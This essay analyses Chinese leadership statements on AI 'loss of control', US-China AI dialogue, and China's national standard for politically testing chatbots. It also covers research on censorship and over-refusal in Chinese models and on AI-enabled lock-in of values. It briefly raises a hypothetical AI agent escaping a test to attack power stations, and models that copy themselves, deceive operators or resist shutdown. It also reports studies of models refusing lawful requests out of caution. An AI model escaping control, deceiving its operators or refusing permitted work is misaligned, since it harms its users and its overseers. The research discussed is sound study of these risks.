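Xi had used the term "loss of control" in speeches before he brought it to an international audience. On 30 January 2026 he spoke to the Politburo about "future industries", a category in Chinese planning that includes quantum technology, fusion energy and robots with AI. *Qiushi* later published the speech as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026).

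In it, Xi called for systems to monitor technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, so that the government could prepare for "technology out of control" (技术失控), ethical failures and the misuse of data. He listed "technology out of control" first, but he was speaking about all future industries, so the phrase could refer to an engineered microbe as easily as to an AI system. In the same passage, he told officials to strengthen the unified leadership of the Party centre and to keep the new industries both lively and well managed. He also warned them against making decisions like the blind men in the fable, who each touch only one part of an elephant.

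On 8 July Xi Jinping told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". According to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), his tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Lu also noticed that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual that day. Nine days later, in Shanghai, Xi applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI itself.

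*Qiushi* published an essay titled "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans" a day before the Shanghai speech, Arcesati notes. She thinks it points to a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment, sense of agency and power. Western debates about AI safety more often concern a superintelligent system that endangers humanity. Under the broader idea, people can also lose control when nothing has malfunctioned, for example when a judge or doctor gets used to approving whatever the machine recommends.

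The wider idea of "human" control fits one-party rule very well if it means that the proper authorities stay in charge of the machines, but it conflicts with one-party rule if it means that ordinary people control the decisions that affect them. The title does not show which meaning the Party intends.

By July, Xi had given similar warnings to the Politburo, Chinese scientists and foreign guests, each stronger or more specific than the last. It is unclear what, if anything, changed his mind. In Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), two American specialists who attended the Shanghai conference described a community of Chinese AI safety experts whose concerns had moved from biased systems and deepfakes to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Chinese experts may have supplied the ideas, as an expert committee had done with "human control" in 2021.

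### AGI or applications

Johnson (2025) makes the fullest case that the Chinese leadership wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Johnson rejects the common view that China puts applications first. He argues that the leadership treats researching the most advanced models and spreading them through the economy as one strategy. In his account, applications bring in money and political support, and the research gives China general AI that no foreigner controls.

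Both central and local governments in China have supported work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The 2017 national AI plan included research on the theory of general AI and on systems that generalise well. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions, Shanghai started a programme that divided AGI into subfields such as robotics and brain-inspired computing, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

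Much of this shows that mentioning AGI had become useful when applying for funding. The competitions were for *applications* of general AI, and some winners in Anhui could get large subsidies if they set up business in the province. Johnson also counts documents that never mention AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for both general and industry-specific large models, but "general" (通用) there means that a model isn't built for a single industry. The phrases he quotes from the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions don't mention AGI either.

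In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, the standard Chinese term for AGI, and to preventing its risks. This is the best evidence for his argument, though he doesn't cite it. Some translators chose "general-purpose AI", and the leaders may have been thinking of chatbots, but they knew the term and gave it official approval.

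The leaders have not made AGI a slogan since. It was missing from the summary of their April 2025 session and from Xi's Shanghai speech. If AGI had become central to the strategy, it would be strange for them to mention it less as Chinese models improved. Johnson could reply that they are hiding their ambitions to avoid provoking tighter American export controls. That is possible, but then his theory would fit the evidence whether or not the leaders mentioned AGI. His point that research and applications support each other is more convincing. China's best laboratories train models close to the frontier, and some of their founders talk openly about AGI.

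Spending is harder to disguise than official language, and in 2025 the Chinese government was not spending as if it expected AGI within a few years. In January it set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Amazon alone planned to spend about $100 billion that year on buildings and equipment, most of it for AI. The state's third chip fund, created in 2024, is more than five times as large as the AI fund, at 344 billion yuan, but China also needs chips for phones, cars and missiles. Private companies are adding large sums, though, and Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud computing.

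Decisions about foreign chips also suggest that China's leaders do not believe the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence, yet US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought that China's own chips were "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in making American policy look successful, but Chinese officials had discouraged these purchases. Leaders who held that belief about AGI would probably buy every H200 they could get while building up their own industry.

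A leader who expected AGI in fifteen years might well accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a rival for the hardware. China's chip policy is therefore better evidence about when the leaders expect AGI than about their ultimate aims. It suggests that they do not expect a decisive breakthrough soon, or doubt that being first would matter so much. The most plausible view is that they treat AI as the most important new industrial technology and AGI as a worthwhile research aim that they are in no great hurry to reach. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed in 2023 that China pursue AGI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The leadership has not announced a programme on that scale, and the computing power and electricity for one would be difficult to hide.

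### The talks with the United States

Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held such talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but had not made them regular. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was winning the AI race. On this view, Washington's wish to talk was already a success for Beijing.

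In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi then visited the White House. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards, while Trump resisted new curbs. The two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

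ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American and Chinese statements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, as CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. The Chinese text does not support reading the dialogue's name as evidence that both governments are preparing for superintelligence.

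An incident channel could be useful even if neither side trusts the other. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and began attacking power stations in the other country, the victims might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. To work, the channel needs people on duty at both ends, an agreed definition of an incident, and a government willing to admit an embarrassing failure. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described plans on 10 November for the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents. Three days later VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, pointed out that he had not said whether the channel was working.

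Admitting failure may be the hardest part for China. A laboratory that loses control of a system must tell its ministry, the ministry must tell the leadership, and the leadership must decide to tell Washington. Local officials in Wuhan faced much simpler choices and still concealed the first Covid cases from Beijing for weeks.

### Humans in military decisions

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second promise is much narrower, because it would leave the two armies free to let machines choose and attack targets in smaller operations, or after a person had approved the start of a large one.

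VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements after the meeting contained the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account, from Xinhua, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He had said much the same in Shanghai about AI in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

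When Xi met Biden in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. That promise was easy to keep, since no government wants a computer to launch its missiles. The promise Bessent described would cover far more and is known only from his account, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

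In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and in July 2026, the month of the Shanghai speech, he reportedly ordered the armed forces to build an "intelligent" military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces are trying to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He warns that commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on whatever the AI recommends unless the rules state clearly which decisions people must make.

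The two goals can coexist on paper because "involved" is such a weak word. It covers both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour before ordering a strike and one who has ten seconds to press a button next to a list of forty targets. Deciding faster than the enemy means giving people less time to think, so if the army wants that advantage badly enough, its officers will end up much closer to the second case.

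Xi has reasons both to insist on human control of autonomous weapons and to relax it. The Party commands the army under a rule that goes back to Mao, and no Party committee controls a weapon that acts autonomously, which is a good reason to keep humans in control. But Xi has also removed most of his senior generals, some of them for damaging his authority, and a leader who distrusts his officers may find obedient machines attractive. Outsiders don't know which consideration matters more to him.

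### Diplomacy, political control or real fear

Sceptics think that Chinese talk of AI safety is aimed mainly at foreign audiences. It makes China look responsible beside the United States, especially now that Trump has promised to oppose global regulation. Xi can also propose strict international rules with little risk that anyone will hold him to them. In Shanghai, after calling for human control, he complained about countries that overstretch the idea of national security, clearly referring to American export controls. Lu leaves open whether the new posture is "strategic or opportunistic".

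Xi also warns about AI at home, which he would have little reason to do if he wanted only to impress foreigners. He spoke to the Politburo about technology getting out of control in January, four months before the two governments agreed to talk, and he warned Chinese scientists in July. The January speech is weaker evidence because the Party chose to publish it, knowing that foreigners would read it. But it appeared in *Qiushi*, whose main readers are Chinese officials. Sacks and Triolo also thought that domestic reasons for Xi's appearance in Shanghai mattered as much as geopolitics.

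The suspicion about political control is better supported. Chinese regulators often begin with what AI systems tell the public. Sheehan cautions safety researchers against reading too much into Xi's call for "emergency response", because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mostly with harmful content and gave less space to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. A system built to detect and stop dangerous AI could also be used against chatbots that discuss Tiananmen, and the internet regulator would have good reason to describe this censorship as part of stopping dangerous AI.

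However, Xi could want political control and also fear losing control of AI. The regulator already had wide powers over content before he began to speak of loss of control, so he didn't need to raise it to justify censorship. A party that insists on leading everything also has a particular reason to dislike systems that nobody can command, because an AI agent that ignored its developers would also ignore the Party. The sceptical reading that Xi's warnings are about political control therefore explains how officials will use his words better than it explains why he chose them.

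So far the leadership has sacrificed little to act on its warnings about AI. It has not publicly delayed the training of a powerful model on safety grounds, and it has not clearly said who is responsible for the worst risks. Sacks and Triolo asked whether the internet regulator, the planning commission or some new body would take charge of AI safety, but could not say. Chinese companies would lose some business abroad under the draft export controls, but safety may not be the only motive for them. Arcesati wondered whether plans of this kind came from fear of unsafe AI or fear that foreigners would obtain Chinese know-how, and the controls serve both purposes.

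A more convincing sign would be a rule that requires companies to test whether their models can copy themselves, deceive their operators or resist shutdown, and that blocks any model that fails, even if its output is acceptable to the censors. Such a rule would slow Chinese laboratories in a race the leadership cares about and would bring no benefit to the propaganda department. Sheehan thinks technical and policy work on loss of control is at an early stage in China, and that Xi's words could help the people doing it.

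## How Party values are built into AI systems

Chinese regulators require companies to test whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, but not yet whether it would resist shutdown. They have set the number of questions and the pass marks for the political test. To write it, officials had to turn the Party's doctrine into something engineers can measure, and their choices show which parts of the doctrine they insist on.

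### The duty and the bans

The legal basis is Article 4 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which requires everyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the core socialist values. The Party adopted this list of twelve values in 2012. Four are ideals for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for individual citizens (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship).

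That list gives engineers little guidance, since almost any government claims to stand for freedom and justice. The same article's list of banned content is easier to apply. It covers incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Similar bans had applied to Chinese websites for years, but Article 9 makes the provider of an AI service responsible as the producer of the content. A social media company can delete a user's post after it appears, but a chatbot company is responsible for everything its model writes, so it has to control the model in advance.

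The April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, went further than the final text. It required generated content itself to "reflect" the core socialist values, which seems hard to apply to non-political content such as a recipe. The government later softened the draft in several ways that suited companies, and the final text puts the duty on the people who provide and use the service.

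Article 17 requires a security assessment for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the provider must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice this covers most public chatbots. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. The rules exempt research, so a laboratory can train any model until it opens a service to the public.

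### The national standard

The numbers are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on a technical document from February 2024. Such standards are formally voluntary, but CEIAS points out that companies have to meet this one to get approval for a public launch. The drafters came from a police research institute, universities, and companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. They included Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who in 2023 had argued for lighter rules.

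The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as content that violates the core socialist values, and they repeat the bans in Article 4 almost word for word. None of the twelve values appears among them, so in the test a model violates the core socialist values when it produces banned content. Nine other risks are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

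Control starts with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters all the data it collects. People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be acceptable.

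The company also has to build four collections for testing the model and screening what goes into it:

| Collection | Minimum size | Use | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000, with weekly updates | Screening data and text | None |
| Questions that may draw out banned content | 2,000, with monthly updates | People check the answers to at least 1,000, and software does the same | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
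| Questions the model must refuse | 500, with monthly updates | At least 300 in a test | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500, with monthly updates | At least 300 in a test | No more than 5 percent refused |

### Testing one model

A Chinese company testing a new chatbot must write a main bank of 2,000 questions. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning core socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. Staff then test the model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank, and up to 100 of its answers may be bad.

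If only 400 of the 2,000 questions concern the eight political risks, about 200 of them will be in the sample. A model could get half of those wrong and still pass this first check, provided it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is stricter, because the model may answer no more than 15 of the 300 questions it is supposed to refuse.

The staff then ask the model 300 questions that it is supposed to answer, and it may refuse no more than 15. A model that wrongly refuses 5 percent of such questions on average would fail this check by chance about two times in five, so a careful company will aim for a refusal rate of about 3 percent.

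The model must be willing to discuss subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the company can't pass the test by training its chatbot to avoid talking about China. If asked about the Party's history, for example, the chatbot has to answer, and the person checking must find nothing in the answer that harms the national image. The test consists almost entirely of bans, but it rewards a model for repeating the Party's line because the official answer is the safest.

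The company can't rely on a filter either, because the 90 percent pass mark applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. The staff therefore have to train the political limits into the model itself, for example by continuing its training on reviewer-approved examples of good and bad answers. Filters are used in addition to this training. Once the chatbot is public, the company must also screen what users type and threaten to suspend those who keep entering banned content.

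Companies grade much of this test themselves. CEIAS thinks they most likely write the harmless questions too, which would let them choose easy ones. But specialised teams from the regulator have audited models' answers to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis quoted by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). The regulator also ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025. It reported that Baichuan, a Beijing company, had stopped using questionable data sources, and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic text. CSET, which published the English translation of the standard, is unsure how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models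 quickly.

### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question up to 100 times. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages the government had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent of the time.

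On 30 less sensitive questions the gap was much smaller, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that one early model with academic origins can't prove it. Most of the models they tested also date from 2023.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in an invented place. In one case Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city,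 but referred the user to official channels when asked about Chinese cities.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising other people or only expressing an opinion. The share of requests that the Chinese models refused was:

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 24 percent | 54 percent |
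| Against the government | 42 percent | 66 percent |

The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people *in favour of* the government. Pan and other researchers had earlier found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. The refusals also fit Lenin's idea of a party that tolerates no organisation outside its control. If the aim were to spread belief in the Party, the models would presumably help to organise rallies in its support.

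But the models also refused 42 percent of the requests that only criticised the government, even though criticism is useful to leaders who have trouble learning what is going wrong. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled criticism as harmless to public order, meaning that it mobilised nobody, 95 percent of the time. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. The refusals are probably due to caution, since a company can get into serious trouble for one bad answer but very little for an unnecessary refusal, unless the question is on the company's own must-answer list.

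### False and slanted answers

Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out everything essential. Unlike refusals, these answers don't let users know that they are missing something. DeepSeek's model gave them 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models they checked. Two other Chinese models did no worse than the American ones, at about 8 percent, so these answers are a less consistent sign of censorship than refusals. In one such answer, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

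DeepSeek's model often has the facts that it leaves out of its answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the reasoning the model writes before answering with the answer itself. According to CEIAS, they found sensitive facts in the reasoning that were missing from the answer or reworded there.

In April 2026 a CEIAS researcher tested whether four Chinese models would repeat the Party's line even when the question wasn't about China. The researcher asked them 40 questions about each of 36 countries, plus Taiwan, on subjects ranging from food to human rights. When Kimi was asked how Australia views the international order, its answer began with Australia but moved on to the Communist Party's leadership and China's peaceful development. On the ten most affected subjects, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24 percent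 of cases in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. This depended far more on the subject of the question than on whether the country was friendly to Beijing.

The models differed widely. Alibaba's Qwen strayed in about 14 percent of these answers in both English and Mandarin, while Zhipu's GLM strayed in 8 percent in English and 62 percent in Mandarin. All four models were strict on Taiwan. When asked about Taiwanese food, Qwen began by stating that the island is an inalienable part of China. These figures are rougher than Pan and Xu's because CEIAS asked each question once, used an AI model to score the answers, and reached the Chinese models through OpenRouter, a marketplace whose suppliers may add their own instructions.

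The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found a similar difference between languages. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, an earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The centre had already reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did (NIST, 2025). The rates behind that ratio were low, however. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for one DeepSeek model at 5 percent of answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese. The centre is also part of a government that wants customers to choose American models.

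Results vary by measure. Pan and Xu found only modestly more refusals in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad was much smaller when they asked in Chinese, partly because the models became evasive. The models sent users to official channels or hedged without openly refusing in 23 percent of their Chinese answers, against 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals therefore misses much of the control that Chinese users encounter. The models were freest in Spanish and Arabic, which would be odd if the leadership mainly wanted to convert foreigners. Companies seem to have trained them for the audience the regulator watches.

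### The same questions to American models

American models aren't neutral either. The ones Liu and colleagues tested refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere, perhaps because helping someone organise in China could put that person in danger. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about politicians. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but the American models Claude and GPT also refused more often when the question was in Chinese. Some of these refusals may have happened only because a model didn't recognise the name.

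American models can also favour Beijing in the answers they give. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Waight and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen without any order from the Chinese government. Companies train their models on text from the internet, and some of the Chinese text comes from media that the state coordinates, so the government shapes these models indirectly, and possibly without meaning to.

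The influence on foreign models is a by-product of something the Party has done for decades. It would continue even if the government repealed every rule on AI, and an American company can't escape it by avoiding Chinese models. But it is weaker than the influence on Chinese models. In Pan and Xu's test, differences between languages were much smaller than those between Chinese and American models, so training data alone can't explain how Chinese models behave.

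### After the weights leave China

Foreigners who run open Chinese models on their own machines avoid the companies' filters, but not all of the censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 as well as in the online chatbot. One would expect this if companies train the limits into the model itself, as the current standard requires. R1 came out in January 2025, after the technical document that preceded the standard but before the standard took effect.

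Developers can remove the political training in two main ways. They can train the model further on accurate answers to the suppressed questions, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025, or they can find and change the weights most closely linked to censorship. Both methods have produced versions that answer political questions and still reason well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is a substantial part of the model, though developers can partly edit it.

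A third way is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of an existing one. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, trained a new model this way from DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model described "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of questions, but it tested only one pair of models. It also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells distilled models to banks. The distillation was mainly for financial reasoning, so the training answers may have contained little political content.

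*Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, is more pessimistic. Its testers consistently found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what the Party calls guidance of public opinion, which means steering what people think as well as blocking what they read. Refusals are easy to notice and fairly easy to remove through training. Flattering descriptions of China's record are harder to remove because nobody has a complete list of the subjects where they appear, and a hotel that wants a chatbot may never check for them.

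### Teaching the doctrine

On 28 November 2025, four weeks after the standard took effect, the Politburo held a study session on governing the "online ecosystem". The session was about what people see and say on the internet, whereas the April session had been about building AI. According to the official summary, Xi said that new technologies made the internet harder to govern but also offered new means of governing it. This remark and his warning about failing the test of the internet suggest that he sees what chatbots say as part of the Party's ideological work.

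Some Party bodies want AI to teach the doctrine directly. In May 2024 a research institute under the regulator introduced a language model trained on Xi Jinping Thought, which foreign journalists nicknamed "Chat Xi PT". Xinhua, the state news agency, has also planned an AI tool for teaching Xi's Thought. These tools are the clearest examples of Chinese AI built to express Party beliefs, because they have to explain the doctrine rather than just refuse questions. But they are for people already studying the doctrine, often because they have to. The regulator has not required ordinary chatbots to teach it.

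### A creed or a list of bans?

The test for ordinary chatbots is mostly a list of bans. No risk on the list concerns class, exploitation or who owns the means of production. A model can probably pass while advising people on how to get very rich, but not if it often encourages them to challenge the Party. As in the rest of its record, the leadership requires adherence to the Leninist part of its doctrine but treats the Marxist part as largely optional.

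The models' answers about China are more favorable than the test requires, since no item in the standard requires praise. CEIAS describes work by the China Media Project, an American research group, on the instructions that Alibaba's Qwen3 generated for itself before answering. For questions about China, these included keeping the answer "positive and constructive" and concentrating on the country's achievements, while for questions about Kenya or Belgium they called for neutrality. Companies may have added the praise to be safe, or the models may have picked it up from state media.

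There is less evidence here for the influence of Xi's personal power. CEIAS mentions a study in which DeepSeek rated Xi more favourably than Western models did, and one of the phrases that recurred in CEIAS's own testing, a "community with a shared future for mankind", is his slogan. But another recurring phrase, "non-interference in internal affairs", dates from 1954, and bans on subversion are much older than his rule. A collective leadership would probably have wanted AI systems to pass much the same test.

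The rules make some concessions to industry. Laboratories are exempt until they open a service to the public, up to one answer in ten may be bad, and companies helped write the standard. The limit on unnecessary refusals keeps chatbots useful, though it also ensures that people who ask about China's system get an answer. Even so, a company cannot launch a public chatbot in China that discusses Tiananmen freely.

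Enforcing that ban makes the models less useful. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao. CEIAS reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found a surely unintended effect in DeepSeek's R1, which wrote code with serious security flaws up to 50 percent more often when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. CTGT's founder told Albergotti that banks hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because the censorship might distort answers about, for example, the Chinese property market.

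The leadership could reduce these losses by encouraging companies to publish a second set of weights for foreigners, without the political training. The 2023 rules seem to allow this, since they cover only services for the public in mainland China. But people in China could download those weights too. If slanted answers drove away many foreign customers and the government still discouraged an uncensored version, it would be putting control of what Chinese people read ahead of the success of an industry it has spent a decade building.

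## What the leadership's outlook could mean for lasting values

The political test for Chinese chatbots is easy to change. If the internet regulator dropped half of the banned subjects next year, companies could retrain their models within months. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about value lock-in, in which one set of values governs for a very long time and people lose the ability to replace it. If advanced AI made this possible, the values that lasted would depend largely on who controlled the technology at that moment and what they believed.

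### How AI could make values last

The philosopher William MacAskill uses ancient China as one of his examples in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Several schools of thought competed there until the state of Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC. Its rulers favoured Legalism, a doctrine of strict laws and harsh punishments, and suppressed the others. The dynasty collapsed after fifteen years, and the Han emperors who followed gradually made Confucianism the official doctrine. Confucianism held that position for most of the next two thousand years but changed a good deal, because officials died and each generation read the old texts in its own way.

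AI could stop this drift. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) describes how people might build an AI system that understands their values well enough to apply them to cases nobody foresaw, which a written constitution can't do. People would store many copies of this system, and other AI systems would do the work of soldiers, police and administrators, checking one another against the stored original. If no rival were strong enough to destroy them, these systems could pursue the same values for millions of years.

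The copies matter because computers can repair them. Suppose each bit (a 0 or a 1) in a stored file has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. If a computer compares three copies every year and corrects any that differ from the majority, the bit is lost only when it flips in at least two copies in the same year. The probability of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With seven copies, the bit would have to flip in at least four, and the probability falls to about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³.

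All this assumes that engineers can give an AI system exactly the values they intend, which they cannot yet do. DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned Tibet, which its engineers surely did not intend. It also assumes that somebody wants to make values permanent, and no public document suggests that the Chinese leadership plans to. The Party has survived partly because its leaders could reinterpret its doctrine. If an AI system had enforced Mao's economic policies after his death, Deng could not have let farmers sell their crops. Xi also insists that AI remain a tool, and a system that enforced his wishes on his successors would control them instead.

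But even pragmatic leaders might want to make the Party's rule permanent. They could leave economic policy open to revision and still use AI to prevent anyone from ever removing the Party from power. Their pragmatism therefore gives little protection against the kind of lock-in they would be most likely to want.

### Succession and the view from abroad

Foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the death or departure of the leader have ended totalitarian regimes, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by Stephen Clare for the British careers charity 80,000 Hours. Advanced AI could weaken all three threats to a regime. It might give one state a decisive military advantage, find dissidents before they can organise, and go on pursuing a dictator's goals after he dies.

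The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends most on what happens when its leader dies. In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" on the blog Econlib (2005), he writes that "succession is the key to longevity", because a lasting regime needs new leaders as committed as the old ones. But while freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they see there may destroy their faith. Caplan therefore worries about technology that solves the problem of succession and about movement towards a world government, which would leave nothing to compare the regime with.

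China after Mao is one of his cases, and Deng's experience fits. Deng visited Japan in October 1978, two months before the meeting that launched his reforms, and came home openly impressed by its trains and factories. Xi's career fits less well. He stayed with a family in Iowa in 1985 and sent his daughter to Harvard, but he has still tightened the Party's control. Perhaps comparing China with other countries discourages Chinese officials less now that their own cities have better trains than American ones.

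Technology could postpone succession by keeping rulers alive. 80,000 Hours repeats MacAskill's examples of Chinese emperors who tried elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead. In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin, both 72, discussing organ transplants, and Xi remarked that people might live to 150 this century. Their small talk is not evidence of a policy. But if a ruler did live that long, one man's judgement would guide China for decades longer, and his colleagues would have even less hope of outlasting him.

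Estimates of the risk of lasting totalitarianism vary widely. Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more (Econlib (2008)). Clare reaches 0.003 percent, or about one in 30,000, by multiplying three guesses: a 10 percent chance that some AI system gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3 percent chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 percent chance that the owner then entrenches itself forever.

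The two men are partly estimating different things, because one considers a thousand years and the other considers permanence. But Clare's last guess also looks low if Finnveden and his co-authors are right that AI makes permanent entrenchment feasible. Raising that guess to 50 percent makes the total 0.15 percent, fifty times as high.

Both estimates concern the whole world, but entrenchment inside China would require much less. Chinese nuclear weapons already deter any foreign army from overthrowing the Party, so the only remaining obstacles are resistance at home and succession. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a ruler who entrenches himself in one great power. In China's case, that would affect 1.4 billion people, even if the rest of the world stayed free.

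### Facial recognition and protest

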